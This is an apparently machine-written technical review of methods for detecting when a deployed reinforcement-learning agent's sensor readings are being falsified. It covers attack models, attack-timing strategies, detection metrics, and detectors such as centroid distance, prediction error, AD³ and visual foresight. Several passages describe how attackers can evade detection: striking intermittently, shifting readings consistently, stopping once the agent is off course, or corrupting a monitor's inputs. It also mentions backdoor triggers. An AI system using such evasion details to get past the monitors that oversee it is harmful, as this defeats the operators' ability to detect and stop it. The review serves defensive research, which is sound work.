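# Detecting the moment a deployed reinforcement-learning agent comes under attack

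## The problem: an agent, an attacker and an unknown starting time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have trained such agents to play games, land simulated spacecraft, drive simulated cars and control robots. After training, an operator may deploy the agent, which then repeatedly reads its sensors and acts until the task ends. An attacker who gains access to the readings can alter them and make the agent act badly without changing its code. Detecting the attack means recognizing from those same readings that they are no longer true, early enough to hand control to a person or a simpler controller.

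The subject combines two lines of research. Adversarial machine learning studies how small, deliberate changes to an input mislead a trained model. Change detection, a much older field from statistics and factory quality control, studies how to find when a stream of data starts to behave differently.

### The decision process

The usual mathematical model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process. Majadas, García and Fernández (2024), in *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning*, write it as M = (S, A, T, R). S is the set of states, each a list of numbers describing the situation, such as a car's position and velocity. A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for that action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

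A policy π is the rule that picks an action in each state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest return, which is the sum of all rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Here training is over and the policy stays fixed.

Each step produces a transition ⟨s, a, s′, r⟩, which records the state, action, next state and reward. If a state has n numbers and an action has m, a transition has 2n + m + 1. A transition has six numbers in "mountain car", a standard test task in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. An episode is one run from start to finish, and in mountain car it lasts at most 200 steps.

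### What the attacker changes

The observation that reaches the agent can differ from the true state of the environment, although in simple test tasks the two are the same until somebody interferes. A common model of this interference is the state-adversarial Markov decision process. In the version used in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), the attacker replaces the state s with a false one, h(s), and may shift each number in it by at most a budget ε. The agent then chooses its action based on the false state, but, as *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) makes explicit, the environment's next state depends on the true one.

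In a corridor of numbered cells, the agent steps right from cell 3 and arrives in cell 4, but the attacker reports cell 1. In the record, the same state and action now lead to a different next state, although the corridor has not changed. At the next step the agent takes the action its policy prescribes for cell 1 while standing in cell 4, and it may end up somewhere it never visits in normal operation. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for detecting abnormal conditions, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) stress that a deployed policy, unlike an image classifier, helps to generate its own future inputs. An attack can therefore leave two traces, the false readings and the real consequences of acting on them, and the consequences can outlast the false readings.

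An attack may also leave only slight traces. Suppose the attacker adds 2 to every reading. The first falsified step looks like a jump from cell 3 to cell 6, which is the only impossible transition in the record. After that, the record runs from 6 to 7 and from 7 to 8, as it should for an agent walking right along this corridor.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets of attack: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and the policy itself. The attacks considered here falsify the state the agent perceives, as did all those Majadas and colleagues used to test their detector.

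Attacks on training are a different problem, because the attacker corrupts the experience from which the agent learns and the policy is already damaged when it is deployed. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) traces the literature on both kinds of attack back to 2017. A detector of the type discussed here assumes that the agent learned its policy without interference and that somebody then recorded clean data from it. If an attacker was present during either stage, the detector will treat the attacker's influence as normal behaviour.

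### When the attacker strikes

Majadas and colleagues used four attack strategies, which differ mainly in when they falsify the state.

The uniform attack, the oldest approach, strikes at every step. The strategically timed attack strikes only when the gap between the agent's most and least preferred actions exceeds a threshold. When the gap is small, a wrong action does little harm, so the attacker avoids the effort and the risk of detection. The Q-value attack strikes when the highest Q-value in the current state is above a threshold. A Q-value is the return the agent can expect after taking a given action in a given state. In these tests, the highest Q-value tended to exceed the threshold near the goal, towards the end of an episode.

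In the multi-objective attack, the attacker is a reinforcement-learning agent trained to balance the damage it does against the number of times it intervenes. A weight w sets the balance, from 0 (only the number of interventions counts) to 1 (only damage counts), and the experiments used 0.2 and 0.7. This attacker learns which perturbation to use, while the other three strategies pick at random from a small predefined set. It also makes detectors harder to score, because it can stop once the agent has reached unfamiliar states. The readings are then true again, but the transitions still look strange. If a detector flags them, its alarm is counted as false, even though the attack caused the agent's trouble.

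Rani and Franceschetti (2026) consider a more capable attacker in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The attacker first eavesdrops to learn how the system moves, then cuts the agent off from it and feeds the agent an invented but plausible sequence of states. Their detector checks whether the rewards and next states still agree, on average, with the agent's learned Q-values. They prove that, given unlimited observation, it can guarantee detection without false alarms only if the errors in the attacker's model shift those averages by more than 2(1 + γ) times a bound on the error in the agent's own Q-values. They call this condition an information advantage. If the attacker is active only a fraction ν of the time, the shift is multiplied by ν. An attacker active on one step in ten can therefore escape guaranteed detection with a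 model ten times as wrong, by this measure, as one who attacks constantly.

### Why detect, if the agent can be hardened

An alternative to detection is to train the agent so that false readings do little harm. Much of the research takes this approach, with real but uneven success. Andam and colleagues compared eight robust training methods, three of them their own, on three simulated robots. They tested each trained agent against 2,328 attackers with different settings. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the agent that scored highest under attack lost about 4% of its return under the worst of three families of attack. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, all eight agents lost between 43% and 82%, even though the researchers had picked the agent that held up best for each method. Robustness in Hopper also came with lower performance when nobody attacked. The agent that did best under attack earned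 2,617 points without one, while the highest score among the eight was 3,555.

Even if an agent were perfectly hardened, its operator would not know that somebody was falsifying its sensors. An alarm lets the operator stop the agent, switch to another sensor or look for the intruder.

However, false readings do not always matter much, and a detector can itself do harm. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, measured average return over a range of perturbation sizes as a share of the return without an attack. One agent in LunarLander, a simulated landing task, fell to 0.590 under the strongest attack on it, while undefended agents in a highway-driving task never fell below 0.969. The researchers also tested a defence that detects suspicious observations and replaces each with the last one that passed as clean. For another LunarLander agent, this defence lowered the score under one attack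 to −2.018, from 0.793 without it. Mohan and colleagues attribute the drop to the distortion that such defences introduce. Detectors can still usefully raise alarms, but the result is evidence against connecting them directly to the control loop, and it shows that the response to an alarm must be designed as carefully as the alarm itself.

### Detection as a change of process

Majadas and colleagues turn the problem into one of change detection. Up to some step k, unknown in advance, the agent's transitions come from the original process M. From step k on, the agent perceives transitions that appear to come from another process, M_δ = (S, A, T_δ, R_δ), in which the next states, the rewards or both follow different rules. Step k is the onset. At each step t the detector chooses between two hypotheses:

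- H0: the transition at step t came from M, so there is no attack.
- H1: the transition at step t came from M_δ, so there is an attack.

M_δ is a convenient simplification. A false reading hides the true state, so what the agent perceives after onset may not satisfy the Markov property. The attack may also be intermittent, with the process switching between M and M_δ, as it does under the three strategies that choose when to attack. In that case, detecting whether a transition is false is a different task from detecting whether an attack has begun, and a detector may do well on one and badly on the other.

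The detector usually has no access to T or T_δ. It uses clean data to give each step a numerical score that grows as the transition looks less like that data. The score could be, for instance, the transition's distance to the nearest centroid of the clean transitions. The alarm time, τ, is the first step at which the score exceeds a threshold.

This is an online problem. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the statistical theory, requires the alarm time to be a "stopping time", meaning the decision to raise an alarm at step n may depend only on data up to that step. Finding a change in a finished recording is easier because the analyst can also use data from after the change. That helps to work out when an intrusion began, but it comes too late to stop the agent. The distinction also matters when judging published results, because a method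 that locates the onset to within five steps may have needed several hundred later steps to do it.

### False alarms, misses and delay

A false alarm is an alarm before onset, or any alarm in a run without an attack. A miss is an attack with no alarm between its onset and its end, or the end of the recording if that comes first. The detection delay is the number of steps from onset to the first alarm after it, which equals τ − k if there was no earlier false alarm. The average run length is the mean number of clean steps before the first false alarm.

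Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between these quantities with a stream of random numbers that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At step 500 the mean rises to 0.1, a change too small to see by eye. The score is a running sum of evidence (CUSUM), and the designer tries two thresholds on the same data.

| Step | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | false alarm | no alarm |
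| 500 | onset | onset |
| 560 | run already stopped | alarm, with a delay of 60 steps |

Any score that exceeds 2 also exceeds 1, so on a given run the lower threshold never triggers an alarm later than the higher one does. An earlier alarm shortens the detection delay if it comes after onset, but it is a false alarm if it comes before onset, as at step 112. Averaged over many runs, a lower threshold therefore shortens delays and produces more false alarms.

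"False-alarm rate" can mean the rate per step or per episode, and the two can differ greatly. If each clean step has a 1% chance of an alarm, independently of the others, the average run length is 100 steps, and a clean episode of 200 steps has an 87% chance of at least one alarm. Xie and colleagues use the term for a third quantity, one divided by the average run length.

The average run length can also mislead. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) points out that a detector can have a long average run length despite a substantial probability of stopping very early, provided its other runs are long enough. For example, a detector that raises an alarm at step 2 in half of all clean runs and at step 20,000 in the rest averages about 10,000 steps, but would be unacceptable in practice. A stricter requirement is to cap the probability of ever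 raising a false alarm, though *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that this often lengthens the detection delay.

Average delay can also be defined in several ways. The conditional average counts only runs in which the detector had not already raised a false alarm. The statistician Gary Lorden's stricter measure, described in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), takes the worst average delay over every possible onset and every possible history before it. Guarantees that hold only after unlimited observation, like Rani and Franceschetti's, do not limit the delay. Their detector averages over all visits to a given state and action since monitoring began, so if an attack starts after 900 clean visits, the next 100 falsified ones move the average by only a tenth of the full shift.

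A missed attack has no detection delay, so anyone who reports a mean delay has to assign it one. Mittag and colleagues treat a miss as if the alarm had come at the last step of the run. When the attack starts at step 166 of 500, each miss therefore counts as a delay of about 333 steps. A mean delay of 167 steps could then come from a detector that takes about that long in every run, or from one that detects the attack immediately in half of the runs and misses it in the rest.

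## Choosing what to monitor: states, transitions, actions or rewards

Each step of a deployed agent yields a state, an action and a reward, and a detector can monitor any of these alone or combine them into transitions. However well it is tuned, a detector cannot catch an attack that leaves the monitored data looking normal. The choice of what to monitor also determines how much access the defender needs. One detector described below needs only a log of actions, while another has to run the agent's policy on images that the agent never received.

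### Single states

The simplest approach compares each state with clean states and ignores what came before. Several detectors of this kind come from image classification, where each picture is independent of the last. The Mahalanobis distance, a common score, measures how far a state lies from the mean of the clean states, allowing for how much each reading normally varies and how the readings vary together. It works well when an attack pushes readings out of their usual range, but it gives a low score to a false state that resembles the clean ones.

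Majadas and colleagues illustrate this with a 3×3 grid, in which s21 is the cell in row 2, column 1, and "up" leads from there to s11. The agent has learned the best route and reaches its goal in four steps. From time step 160 on, whenever the agent enters s11, an attacker makes it observe s01 instead, one cell further up. The true transition is ⟨s21, up, s11, r⟩, but the agent perceives ⟨s21, up, s01, r⟩.

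Two detectors monitor this agent, each using the distance to the nearest centroid as its score. One has a centroid for every legitimate state, and the other has one for every legitimate transition. After step 160, the state-based score stays flat because s01 is a legitimate state with its own centroid. The transition-based score rises each time the false report appears because no single move goes up two rows. If the cells are coded by row and column, the false transition differs from the true one by one row, so the distance between them is 1.

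Majadas and colleagues built this example as an illustration, and it depends on the attacker choosing a state that the detector already knows. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) measured the same weakness in a harder task, though with a fault instead of an attack. They replaced the readings in recorded LunarLander runs with ones from up to ten steps earlier, so every reading was genuine but out of date. Three detectors that judged each state on its own reached an AUROC between 0.504 and 0.509, practically chance. A detector that predicted each state from the previous state and action reached 0.688, which is better but still poor.

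Monitoring single states is sometimes enough. The same study averaged results over four faults: random noise, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift in all readings, and a stuck actuator. In Humanoid, a simulated walking figure with 45 readings, the Mahalanobis distance, which is state-based, scored 0.959 and prediction error scored 0.958. In Acrobot, a two-link pendulum with six readings, they scored 0.645 and 0.905. Three of these faults distort the readings directly, which should favour a state-based detector, so the gap in Acrobot is a reason not to rely on one in an untested task.

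### Transitions and prediction error

Majadas and colleagues check a transition by measuring its distance to clean ones. The main alternative is a dynamics model, usually a neural network f trained on clean data to predict the next state from the current state and action. After each step the detector compares the prediction with the state that the agent receives:

score = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖

In the grid, the model would predict s11 after a move up from s21, so the reported state, s01, would give a prediction error of one row.

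In Mittag and colleagues' comparison across six simulated tasks and four faults, a single model of this kind had an average AUROC of 0.911 and a mean delay of 11.8 steps, while the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.827 and a delay of 53.1 steps. PEDM, a group of models that also allows for randomness in the environment, reached an AUROC of 0.917 but took roughly 350 times as long to score each transition.

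Checking predictions against the received state seems to matter a good deal. Another detector in the comparison trained several dynamics models and scored only how much their predictions disagreed, not whether they matched the next state. It averaged 0.864, about the same as the 0.861 for an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce clean states one at a time.

Prediction error has two weaknesses. It may be large only because the moment is hard to predict, such as when a robot's foot strikes the ground. It may also be small after the first step of an attack if the false readings are consistent with one another, as with the constant shift in the corridor example.

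Mittag and colleagues tested how much knowing the action helps by comparing two versions of their detector, which combines predictions forwards and backwards in time. The versions were identical except that one ignored the action. Including the action raised the average AUROC by 0.010 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.011) and cut the detection delay from 17.5 steps to 11.1.

The gain from including actions is small because a trained policy is predictable. Suppose the grid agent moves up from s21 and the attacker reports s20, the cell to the left. This agent always goes up from s21, so the clean data never contain a move from s21 to s20, and a detector can flag the false report without seeing the action. It would need the action if the agent sometimes went left from s21, because the reported move would then be legitimate after "left". The policies in the comparison were nearly as predictable, with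 only small random variations added to their actions. Mittag and colleagues suggest that the gain might be larger for agents that act more randomly, but they did not test this. Their pilot had shown a larger gain of 0.09, but it used a single policy and compared late scores with early ones from the same run, so ordinary drift can be counted as detection. Most operators log the action anyway, so getting even the smaller gain takes little extra work.

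Adding a score for unfamiliar combinations of state and action did not help. The AUROC barely changed, and the detection delay grew by about 5 steps. None of the four faults involves an attacker who steers the agent into unfamiliar states and then stops. The added score might help in that case, because every later transition could follow the normal dynamics even though the states are unfamiliar.

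### Actions

An attacker usually falsifies states to change what the agent does, which suggests monitoring the agent's actions. Tekgul and Marchal (2021) did this in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* with the Action Distribution Divergence Detector, or AD³. It relies on the observation that after a given action, a trained agent is much more likely to take some actions than others. The detector works in four steps.

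1. Run the agent for 12 clean episodes and count how often each action follows each other action. These counts give the learned distribution.
2. Run 24 more clean episodes. After a warm-up period in each, compare the distribution of the episode so far with the learned one at every step, and set the threshold at a high percentile of the resulting values.
3. In deployment, keep updating the distribution of the current episode and make the same comparison.
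4. Raise an alarm if the comparison exceeds the threshold by enough during a time window.

The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose a clean agent with two actions follows "up" with "up" 90% of the time. Under attack, the share falls to 60%. With P as the current distribution and Q as the learned one, the divergence is 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31.

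The warm-up is necessary because small samples produce the same effect by chance. After five such pairs, a clean agent has a 7% probability of exactly three "ups", which gives the same 0.31. In Pong the warm-up lasted 400 steps and the window 200, so the detector could not raise an alarm in the first 400 steps of an episode. The rule in step 4 of AD³ is ambiguous. The paper describes its parameter r as a percentage by which the divergence must exceed the threshold, but the values used, from 0.6 to 1.0, look more like the share of the window that must lie above it.

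Tekgul and Marchal tested AD³ on three Atari games, each with three agents and five attacks that changed any pixel by at most 1% of its range. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes a new pattern of pixel changes for every state. OSFW computes a pattern early in each episode and reuses it, and the other three attacks use patterns prepared in advance. They reported precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of attacked episodes detected) over ten episodes.

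In Pong, the detector had perfect recall and no false alarms in all 15 combinations of agent and attack. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, it did equally well in 12. In the other three there were still no false alarms, but recall fell to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Tekgul and Marchal explain that these attacks changed few actions, as few as 20–30% in some episodes, which left the agent's usual behaviour largely intact. Some of these attacks also left the agent's score high, but the detector can miss harmful attacks too. Its recall was 0.8 for FGSM against an agent trained with the DQN algorithm, and in the same paper FGSM cut that agent's average score from 34 to 0.

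Breakout was harder because attacked episodes could end after as few as 112 steps, before the action distribution had settled. For the DQN agent, precision was 0.7 against four attacks, and both precision and recall were 0.2 against the fifth. If the test used as many clean episodes as attacked ones, a precision of 0.7 with perfect recall means a false alarm in about four out of ten clean episodes. In slides of the same title, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues say the detector is not effective in Breakout.

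Even the good results are probably better than a defender would get in practice. For each game and agent, Tekgul and Marchal chose the combination of percentile, warm-up and window with the best F1 score. F1 combines precision and recall, and measuring recall requires attacked episodes, so a defender who has never seen the attack could not tune the detector this way.

AD³ also assumes that the attack continues throughout the episode. The AD³ paper acknowledges that an attacker who knows about the detector could lure the agent into one particular state with a few well-chosen changes, or could strike less often, though this would do less damage. An attack that starts late causes a similar problem. If it starts after 1,000 clean steps, the first 100 attacked steps make up only 9% of the episode's record.

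### Visual foresight

Lin, Liu and colleagues had already combined frame prediction with action monitoring in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017). Their detector predicts the current video frame from several earlier frames and the actions taken. It then runs the policy on both the predicted frame and the received one, and adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. If the policy assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to three actions on the predicted frame and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on the received one, the score is 1.4, out of a possible 2. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the agent acts on the predicted frame instead.

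With this design, prediction errors don't affect the score if the policy would choose the same action, even when the two frames differ in thousands of pixels. Training requires no examples of attacks, but it does require a lot of clean data. Lin and colleagues trained each model on a million frames.

The frame-prediction method was tested on five Atari games against three attack methods, with half of all steps attacked. It compared favourably with three detectors designed for single images. The test counted only attacks that changed the agent's action, which is stricter than also giving credit for detecting failed attempts. In a separate test on Pong, detection improved as the frame predictions became more accurate, so the method suits games and controlled settings better than the open world.

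The attacker in these tests knew the policy but not the defence. Lin and colleagues recognized that an attacker who knew about the defence could start earlier and corrupt the frames from which the model predicts. They argued that this would require attacking more steps, which would make the attack easier to spot.

Tekgul and Marchal later reimplemented visual foresight and tested it on Pong against their five attacks, each of which made an undefended agent lose every game. With visual foresight, the agent lost no games under FGSM, but it lost all ten under OSFW and all ten under the version of OSFW prepared in advance. With AD³, it lost no games under any attack. The comparison favors AD³ because the researchers stopped the game when AD³ raised an alarm and did not count it as a loss, whereas the agent using visual foresight had to keep playing.

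### Later work

Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers have developed their ideas further. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, replace the predicted frame with a predicted internal state. Their agent has a world model, a network that keeps a memory h of the past and combines it with the current image x into a compressed description z of the present. Starting from the distribution of z given both h and x, the detector measures three KL divergences:

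- A, to the distribution the model would give from its memory alone;
- B, to the one it would give with neither memory nor image;
- C, to the one it would give from the image alone.

It raises an alarm when A > B − C. A measures how surprising the image is under the model, and B − C measures how much the image by itself helps to explain the present. An image unlike anything in training tends to raise A and lower B − C. Because the threshold comes from the model, nobody has to guess in advance how large an anomaly will be. The drawback is that the operator has no setting for trading false alarms against delay. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the method on lasting changes to the environment, such as cars that become invisible in Freeway, but not on attacks.

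*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) is the closest successor to action-based detection. It scores each state together with the action the agent takes in it, so detection does not have to wait for an episode's statistics to settle. The score is the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, trained on clean episodes. This uncertainty is low for state-action pairs with many similar pairs in the clean data and high for unfamiliar ones. Because the model takes a whole episode as input, the detector places the suspicious pair inside recorded clean episodes and averages the results, leaving out the extremes.

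Across seven games, PolicyGuard's average AUROC was 0.856 when an image pattern triggered the attack and 0.859 when an opponent's behaviour did. These were backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with training so that the agent misbehaves when a trigger appears. The results may not carry over to an agent with a sound policy. In the 3×3 grid, for example, an agent told it is in s01 takes its usual action for s01, and that state-action pair looks normal on its own.

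The survey by Wu and colleagues lists other detectors, including one for robot path planning based on principal component analysis, a standard way of reducing many measurements to a few.

*Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) uses only the sequence of visited states. It treats each episode as a string of symbols and counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn it into the best route. In a 5×5 maze, Lee and Shim generated 1,000 episodes per condition and compared the average counts before and after randomly altering how the agent moved. TheCount differed significantly at all four levels of alteration, but it averaged 2.65 in clean episodes, 2.19 at the second level and 3.05 at the third, so a detector of this kind must flag both increases and decreases. Lee and Shim did not test the method on attacks,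 and comparing large sets of episodes is too slow to stop an attack during a single episode.

Zollicoffer and colleagues point out that rewards often arrive too late for an early alarm. However, a detector that ignores rewards cannot detect an attack that changes only rewards. When Mittag and colleagues made such an attack, the scores of all their transition detectors stayed the same. The Q-value check by Rani and Franceschetti, described earlier, does use rewards.

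The table compares the main signals. "Attacks" in the last column means falsified observations during deployment.

| Signal | What it catches | What it misses | Access needed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single states | Readings outside their normal range | A normal state reported at the wrong time | States | Attacks and faults |
| Distance to clean transitions | Moves absent from the clean data | False readings that fit together | States, actions and usually rewards | Attacks |
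| Prediction error | Moves that contradict the learned dynamics | False readings that fit together | States and actions, with enough clean data to train a model | Faults |
| Action sequences | Sustained attacks that change the agent's habits | Infrequent attacks, and attacks that end the episode quickly | Actions | Attacks |
| Visual foresight | Frames that change the agent's choice of action | Some attacks that reuse one pattern | Frames, actions and the ability to run the policy | Attacks |
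| State–action pairs | Unfamiliar responses to a state | Normal responses to a false but familiar state | States and actions, plus final rewards of clean episodes | Backdoor triggers |
| State sequences across episodes | Lasting changes in the agent's route | Brief attacks | States from many episodes | Changed dynamics |
| Rewards | Altered or falling rewards | Harm that has not yet affected the reward | Rewards | Altered rewards |

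## Turning transitions into one number: distance to the nearest centroid

A transition can reveal a move that the environment does not allow, but it is a list of numbers, and raising an alarm requires a single number to compare with a threshold. Majadas and colleagues summarize the clean transitions as a set of centroids and use the distance from each new transition to its nearest centroid as that number.

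### The procedure

The first four steps take place before deployment, and the fifth runs while the agent is working.

1. Run the trained policy without further learning and without an attacker. Majadas and colleagues ran 200 episodes and report about 25,000 transitions for each environment.
2. Store each transition as a vector τ = (s, a, s′, r). In mountain car, the vector (−0.500, 0.010, 2, −0.489, 0.011, −1) describes a car that starts at position −0.500 with velocity 0.010, accelerates to the right (action 2), arrives at −0.489 with velocity 0.011 and receives a reward of −1.
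3. Group the vectors with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It starts from k trial centroids, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two operations until the centroids settle.
4. Keep the k centroids, along with each cluster's radius, which can serve as a threshold.
5. At each deployed step, compute the Euclidean distance from the new transition to every centroid. The smallest distance is the score:

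score = min over j of d(τ, cⱼ), where d(τ, c) = √Σᵢ (τᵢ − cᵢ)²

With 1,024 centroids and six numbers per transition, each step requires about 6,000 squared differences, which is negligible work for a computer.

Suppose one centroid coincides with the example vector, and the attacker reports a next position that is 0.025 too high. The false transition is then 0.025 from that centroid, though another centroid may be closer. In mountain car, the next position equals the old position plus the new velocity, except when the car hits the left-hand wall. Centroids away from the wall also satisfy this rule, because they are averages of transitions that satisfy it. The false transition breaks the rule by 0.025, so it lies at least 0.025/√3, or about 0.014, from every such centroid. The score can therefore detect violations of a rule that nobody has specified.

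If the attacker keeps adding 0.025 to the position, the rule holds again from the next step, as with the constant shift in the corridor, and the score may return to normal.

### What one number keeps and what it loses

Mountain car produces six numbers per step, and Acrobot produces fourteen. Detecting a change in all of them at once would require estimating how they normally vary together. Dividing each number's range into ten intervals would give a million combinations in mountain car and 100 trillion in Acrobot, far too many to estimate their probabilities from 25,000 transitions. The distance to the nearest centroid reduces each transition to one number, so the standard rules of change detection apply to the resulting stream.

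The score measures how unusual a transition is but doesn't identify the cause. A false position, an unexpected reward and a harmless visit to a new place can all produce the same distance. An operator can recover some information about the cause by logging the nearest centroid and the reading that contributed most to the distance.

An attack can also lower the score. If a clean transition differs from its centroid by a vector e and the attacker adds δ, the squared distance to that centroid becomes |e|² + 2e·δ + |δ|². The middle term is negative when δ points back towards the centroid. Small attacks are therefore hard to detect when |e| is large, which is the main reason for using many clusters.

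### Choosing the number of clusters

Majadas and colleagues tested their detector with 64, 256 and 1,024 clusters. Results generally improved with more clusters, and they chose 1,024. They supported this choice with the elbow method, which involves plotting distortion against the number of clusters, k, and finding the point where the curve flattens. Distortion measures how poorly the centroids fit the data. The table gives the average distortion over ten runs with random starting centroids.

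| Clusters | Grid | Cart-pole | Mountain car | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,606,202.8 | 7,582.1 | 338.9 | 99,099.4 |
| 16 | 306,451.4 | 3,186.0 | 111.6 | 66,985.2 |
| 32 | 67,827.8 | 1,292.7 | 30.5 | 42,092.5 |
| 64 | 20,793.1 | 613.8 | 9.8 | 25,867.1 |
| 128 | 3,740.5 | 291.3 | 3.4 | 15,856.7 |
| 256 | 444.6 | 139.6 | 1.3 | 9,768.1 |
| 512 | 0.0 | 76.5 | 0.5 | 5,648.1 |
| 1,024 | 0.0 | 40.9 | 0.2 | 2,995.3 |
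| 2,048 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 0.1 | 1,223.5 |

Majadas and colleagues do not define distortion. It is probably the same as "inertia" in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, which is the sum of squared distances from all points to their nearest centroids. The figures support this reading. In mountain car, the distortion falls by a factor of 3.7 between 16 and 32 clusters and 3.1 between 32 and 64. A sum of unsquared distances would fall by a factor of at most about two each time, because doubling the number of clusters can at best roughly halve the distances when data vary smoothly.

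Under that interpretation, a clean transition is typically √(distortion / 25,000) from its centroid. The next table compares this distance with the largest change the attacks could make to any one reading.

| Environment | Typical clean distance, 64 clusters | Typical clean distance, 1,024 clusters | Largest change to one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Cart-pole | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
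| Acrobot | 1.02 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

With 1,024 clusters, the largest change is about nine times the typical clean distance in mountain car and twenty times in cart-pole, but only two times that distance in Acrobot. Four of Acrobot's six readings change by at most 0.025, or 7% of the typical clean distance. These are upper limits, and each attack was limited to six predefined changes, some of them minor.

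This calculation does not fit the grid. With at most 30 steps per episode, 200 episodes yield no more than 6,000 transitions. Even with 25,000, the distortion for eight clusters would mean a typical distance of 8.0 on a board whose coordinates run only from 1 to 10. The vectors probably contained larger numbers, such as a big reward at the goal. From 512 clusters onwards, the distortion is zero because every stored transition coincides with a centroid, so the centroids are just a list of known moves.

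The case for stopping at 1,024 clusters is weaker than the elbow method suggests. In Acrobot, doubling the clusters to 2,048 cuts the distortion by another 59%, but the drop is barely visible on a graph where distortion starts at 99,099. The elbow method also measures only how well the centroids fit clean data. It would be more useful to compare the typical distance from a clean transition to its nearest centroid with the smallest falsification the operator needs to catch.

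That clean distance should come from episodes that k-means has not seen, because the centroids are fitted to the training data and distances measured on that data are therefore too small. Holding out individual transitions is not enough, since steps from the same episode resemble one another. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) addresses this problem for a related distance score by scoring each calibration observation against data from all the other trajectories.

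### Scaling the readings

Majadas and colleagues don't mention rescaling the readings, and without it the distance depends on their units. In mountain car, position runs from −1.2 to 0.6 and velocity from −0.07 to 0.07. Falsifying either reading by 0.025 adds the same amount to the raw distance, even though 0.025 is 1.4% of the position range and 18% of the velocity range. If the designer divides each reading by its range, the change in velocity counts about 13 times as much as the change in position, or 165 times after squaring.

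Acrobot has the opposite problem. The attack's largest change to each of the six readings is 1.2% to 1.3% of that reading's range, but in raw units these changes run from 0.025 for the readings that describe the angles to 0.71 for the faster of the two angular velocities. The typical clean distance of 0.35 probably also comes mostly from the angular velocities. If so, a detector that uses raw units would be almost unable to detect a false angle.

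The usual remedy is to standardize: subtract each reading's clean mean and divide by its clean standard deviation, σᵢ. The distance becomes

d(τ, c) = √Σᵢ ((τᵢ − cᵢ)/σᵢ)²

where τ and c are in the original units. If position had a standard deviation of 0.3 and velocity one of 0.03, a change of 0.025 would count as 0.08 in position and 0.83 in velocity. Standardizing has to come before clustering, because k-means uses the same distances to form its groups. The means and standard deviations must then stay fixed during deployment, or an attacker could gradually shift them.

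Actions and values that never change need separate treatment. The reward in mountain car is −1 at every step, so its standard deviation σ is zero and can't be used as a divisor. Dropping the reward would hide any attack on it, so setting a small minimum for σ is safer. Action codes are arbitrary, but their numerical values affect the distance. In mountain car the codes are 0, 1 and 2, so in raw units a different action adds at least 1 to the distance, 40 times the largest false change in position. In the grid, the codes 0 to 3 stand for directions, and direction 0 counts as closer to 1 than to 3. Giving each action its own column, with a 1 for the action taken and 0 for the rest, removes this false ordering.

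Standardizing has a drawback too, because it magnifies readings that barely vary in clean data, including any harmless noise in them. Even so, the available evidence favours it. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) compared raw and standardized distances on six Atari games. It scored each image by the distance from the internal features that the agent's network computes for it to the closest of several centroids, one per action, rather than clustering transitions. Averaged over the 12 tests with adversarial changes, accuracy was 71% with raw distances and 93% with standardized ones, where guessing would give 50%. Part of the gap may come from the threshold, because the formula used to set it assumes every raw feature has a standard deviation of 1.

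### One centroid with covariance

Standardizing treats each reading separately, whereas the Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how readings vary together. In the form that Mittag and colleagues use, the score of a vector x is

M(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the clean data and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of readings varies together. The term λI adds a small number to the diagonal so the matrix can be inverted. If Σ is diagonal and λ is zero, M is the square of the standardized distance to a single centroid.

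Mountain car shows how well this score can work and how much it depends on λ. Because the next position equals the old position plus the new velocity, clean transitions have no variation in one direction, and any movement in that direction is suspicious. An attack that adds 0.025 to the next position raises the average score by 208 to 625 if λ is 0.000001, but only by 2 to 6 if λ is 0.0001. Clean transitions score no more than about 4 on average, so the attack is obvious with the smaller λ but could be missed with the larger one.

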